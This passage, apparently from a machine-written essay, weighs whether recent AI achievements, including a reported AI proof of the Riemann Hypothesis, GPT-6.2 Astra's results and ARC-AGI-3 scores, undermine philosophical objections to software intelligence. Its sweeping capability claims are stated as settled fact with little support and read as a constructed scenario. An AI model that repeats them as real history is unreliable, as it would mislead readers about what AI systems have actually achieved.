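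Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, interprets the Riemann proof differently. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The two readings are closer than they seem. Programs have succeeded in mathematics and in games with a score, and failed in research that experts have to judge, as one would expect if they learn best from exact feedback.

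The comparison with Deep Blue is too harsh, though, because its successors are much broader. GPT-6.2 Astra analyses spreadsheets, plays unfamiliar games and controls a simulated robot. Fleming suggests testing whether intelligence is only apparent by changing the problem slightly, for example by adding a row to a chessboard. ARC-AGI-3 goes further by making each game new, and the best models pass. It doesn't test whether they could cope with a situation that has no fixed rules or no clear goal, and the laundry and the rejected research papers are reasons to doubt that they could.

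### How the three objections to software fare

The mathematical-limit view fits the evidence least well. Landgrebe and Smith held that a network can learn only from records of the past, but no record contained the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games or a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. They could fairly reply that games and proofs are simple systems in their sense, unlike a conversation or a household, but this would concede a lot, since mathematics was where human thought seemed hardest to mechanise. The theorem about learning from human data is also less relevant to programs that improve by having their answers checked.

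Proofs that AI systems write in Lean don't refute Penrose's argument, because they are proofs in a formal system, and he never denied that programs can find those. His argument implies that people can see some truths that no program can establish. But nobody has named such a truth, and it has become harder to believe that the ability to see them is what makes people good at mathematics. Either Claude has some of the insight that Feferman thought mathematicians rely on, or doing mathematics takes less of it than he thought.

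Chirimuuta's own conclusion still holds, because it allows for an alien kind of intelligence in networks. Claude's proof, which no person fully understands, fits that description well. But extending her argument to general intelligence implies that the cost should rise steeply as programs become more general, and so far it has not. According to OpenAI's results, reported in IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed GPT-6 Astra on a broad test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

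How much this should change someone's opinion depends on what they expected. Suppose that a year ago a supporter of software gave a probability of 0.10 to near-perfect scores on unfamiliar games and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by now, and a supporter of practical dependence gave 0.02. These numbers are invented, but the first is low because forecasters still expected the proof around 2035 a week before it appeared. The likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise the probability of the software view from 50% to 83%. A ratio of 20, as in the earlier example, would require a program that handles as wide a range of unfamiliar problems as people do, and no program does yet.

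A supporter of practical dependence can still point to the robot that can't load a washing machine, the price of each ARC-AGI-3 run and the trillions of words in training data. These are the areas where living brains are clearly ahead, but the lead can shrink quickly. A change of control software alone cut the price of standing up three bottles from $164 to $13 per attempt.

The performance of present AI systems does not count against biological naturalism, because Searle's Chinese room already gives perfect answers without understanding them. A proof checker is even a good example of his point, since it compares symbols by their shape and does not understand what a prime number is.
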